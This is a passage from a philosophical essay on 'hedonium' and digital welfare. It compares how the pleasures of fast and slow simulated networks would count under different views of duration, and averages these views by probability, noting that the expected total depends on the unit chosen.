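A fast digital processor could still produce more total pleasure by switching between many simulated networks. Suppose it needs 10 nanoseconds to update one network, and each network needs an update every tenth of a millisecond to keep pace with a brain. The processor could run 10,000 networks, and in one second of clock time each would have a pleasure lasting the full second, for a total of 10,000 seconds. But each network would be idle 99.99% of the time. Someone who thinks nothing is felt during the pauses will say that none of these pleasures lasts 100 milliseconds without a break, so they all fall below the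 minimum.

If the minimum is a number of steps and welfare is measured in clock time, a cycle that takes ten times as long produces ten times as much pleasure from the same number of operations. The engineer should therefore use a lot of slow, cheap hardware. This is an awkward result for hedonium, which was supposed to save resources by finishing each pleasure sooner. It also looks suspicious that an engineer could improve a pleasure without limit by slowing it down.

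If felt duration measures welfare, the engineer should complete as many cycles as possible, which isn't the same as making each cycle fast. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate by Hanson that doubling a mind's speed would take close to double the hardware, up to speeds well beyond a human's. On that estimate, 10,000 slow minds need about as much hardware as one mind that runs 10,000 times faster, and they live through the same amount of felt time. The fast mind gets a longer life before any given date, which matters to it but adds nothing to the total. For a bare pleasure, what matters is the number of cycles per unit of energy.

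An engineer unsure which of these views is right would do best to chain the cycles. The chain meets a minimum duration in seconds that separate cycles are too short to meet, and it also meets a minimum number of steps. If felt duration counts, the chain still contains 100,000 cycles. Holding one state is riskier, because if it is a single unchanging pleasure, it may contain nothing to count 100,000 times.

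### Averaging over the four cases

Someone who can't decide between the four rows of the table might give each a probability and take the average. With 25% on each, the expected pleasure in one second of running is

0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10,000 + 0.25 × 1 = 2,500.5 seconds.

The row that uses felt duration contributes all but half a second of this total. If its probability falls to 1% and the other rows share the rest equally, the total is about 101 seconds, and that row still contributes 99% of it. Its share falls to half only if its probability is about one in 15,000.

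This limits how much Mogensen's argument can change the total. If someone accepted it and lowered their confidence in felt duration from 70% to 20%, roughly the change he recommends for animals, that row's contribution would fall from 7,000 seconds to 2,000. That is still thousands of times larger than any other row's contribution. Doubt about whether the chip feels anything would shrink every row in the same proportion, so it wouldn't change their relative sizes.

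Oddly, the engineer can increase the average just by speeding up the chip, without learning anything about pleasure. At one microsecond per cycle, the felt-duration row rises to 100,000 seconds, while the other three don't change. If the chip is fast enough, even a very small probability that felt duration matters can therefore outweigh everything else.

The average also depends on the choice of unit. The calculation assumes that a second of ordinary human pleasure is worth the same whichever view is right. If we are split evenly between the two rows with a minimum in steps, a second on the chip is then worth about 5,000 human seconds on average. But we could instead assume that one cycle is worth the same on both views. A human second is then worth 10 cycles if felt duration counts and 100,000 cycles if clock time does, or about 50,000 on average. The chip runs 100,000 cycles in a second,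 so its second is worth only about two human seconds.

People know what a second of their own pleasure is like, but not what a cycle is like, if it is like anything. That is a good reason to hold the value of the human second fixed, as the first calculation does. But the two methods give answers 2,500 times apart from the same probabilities, so there is little reason to be confident in the size of the expected total.
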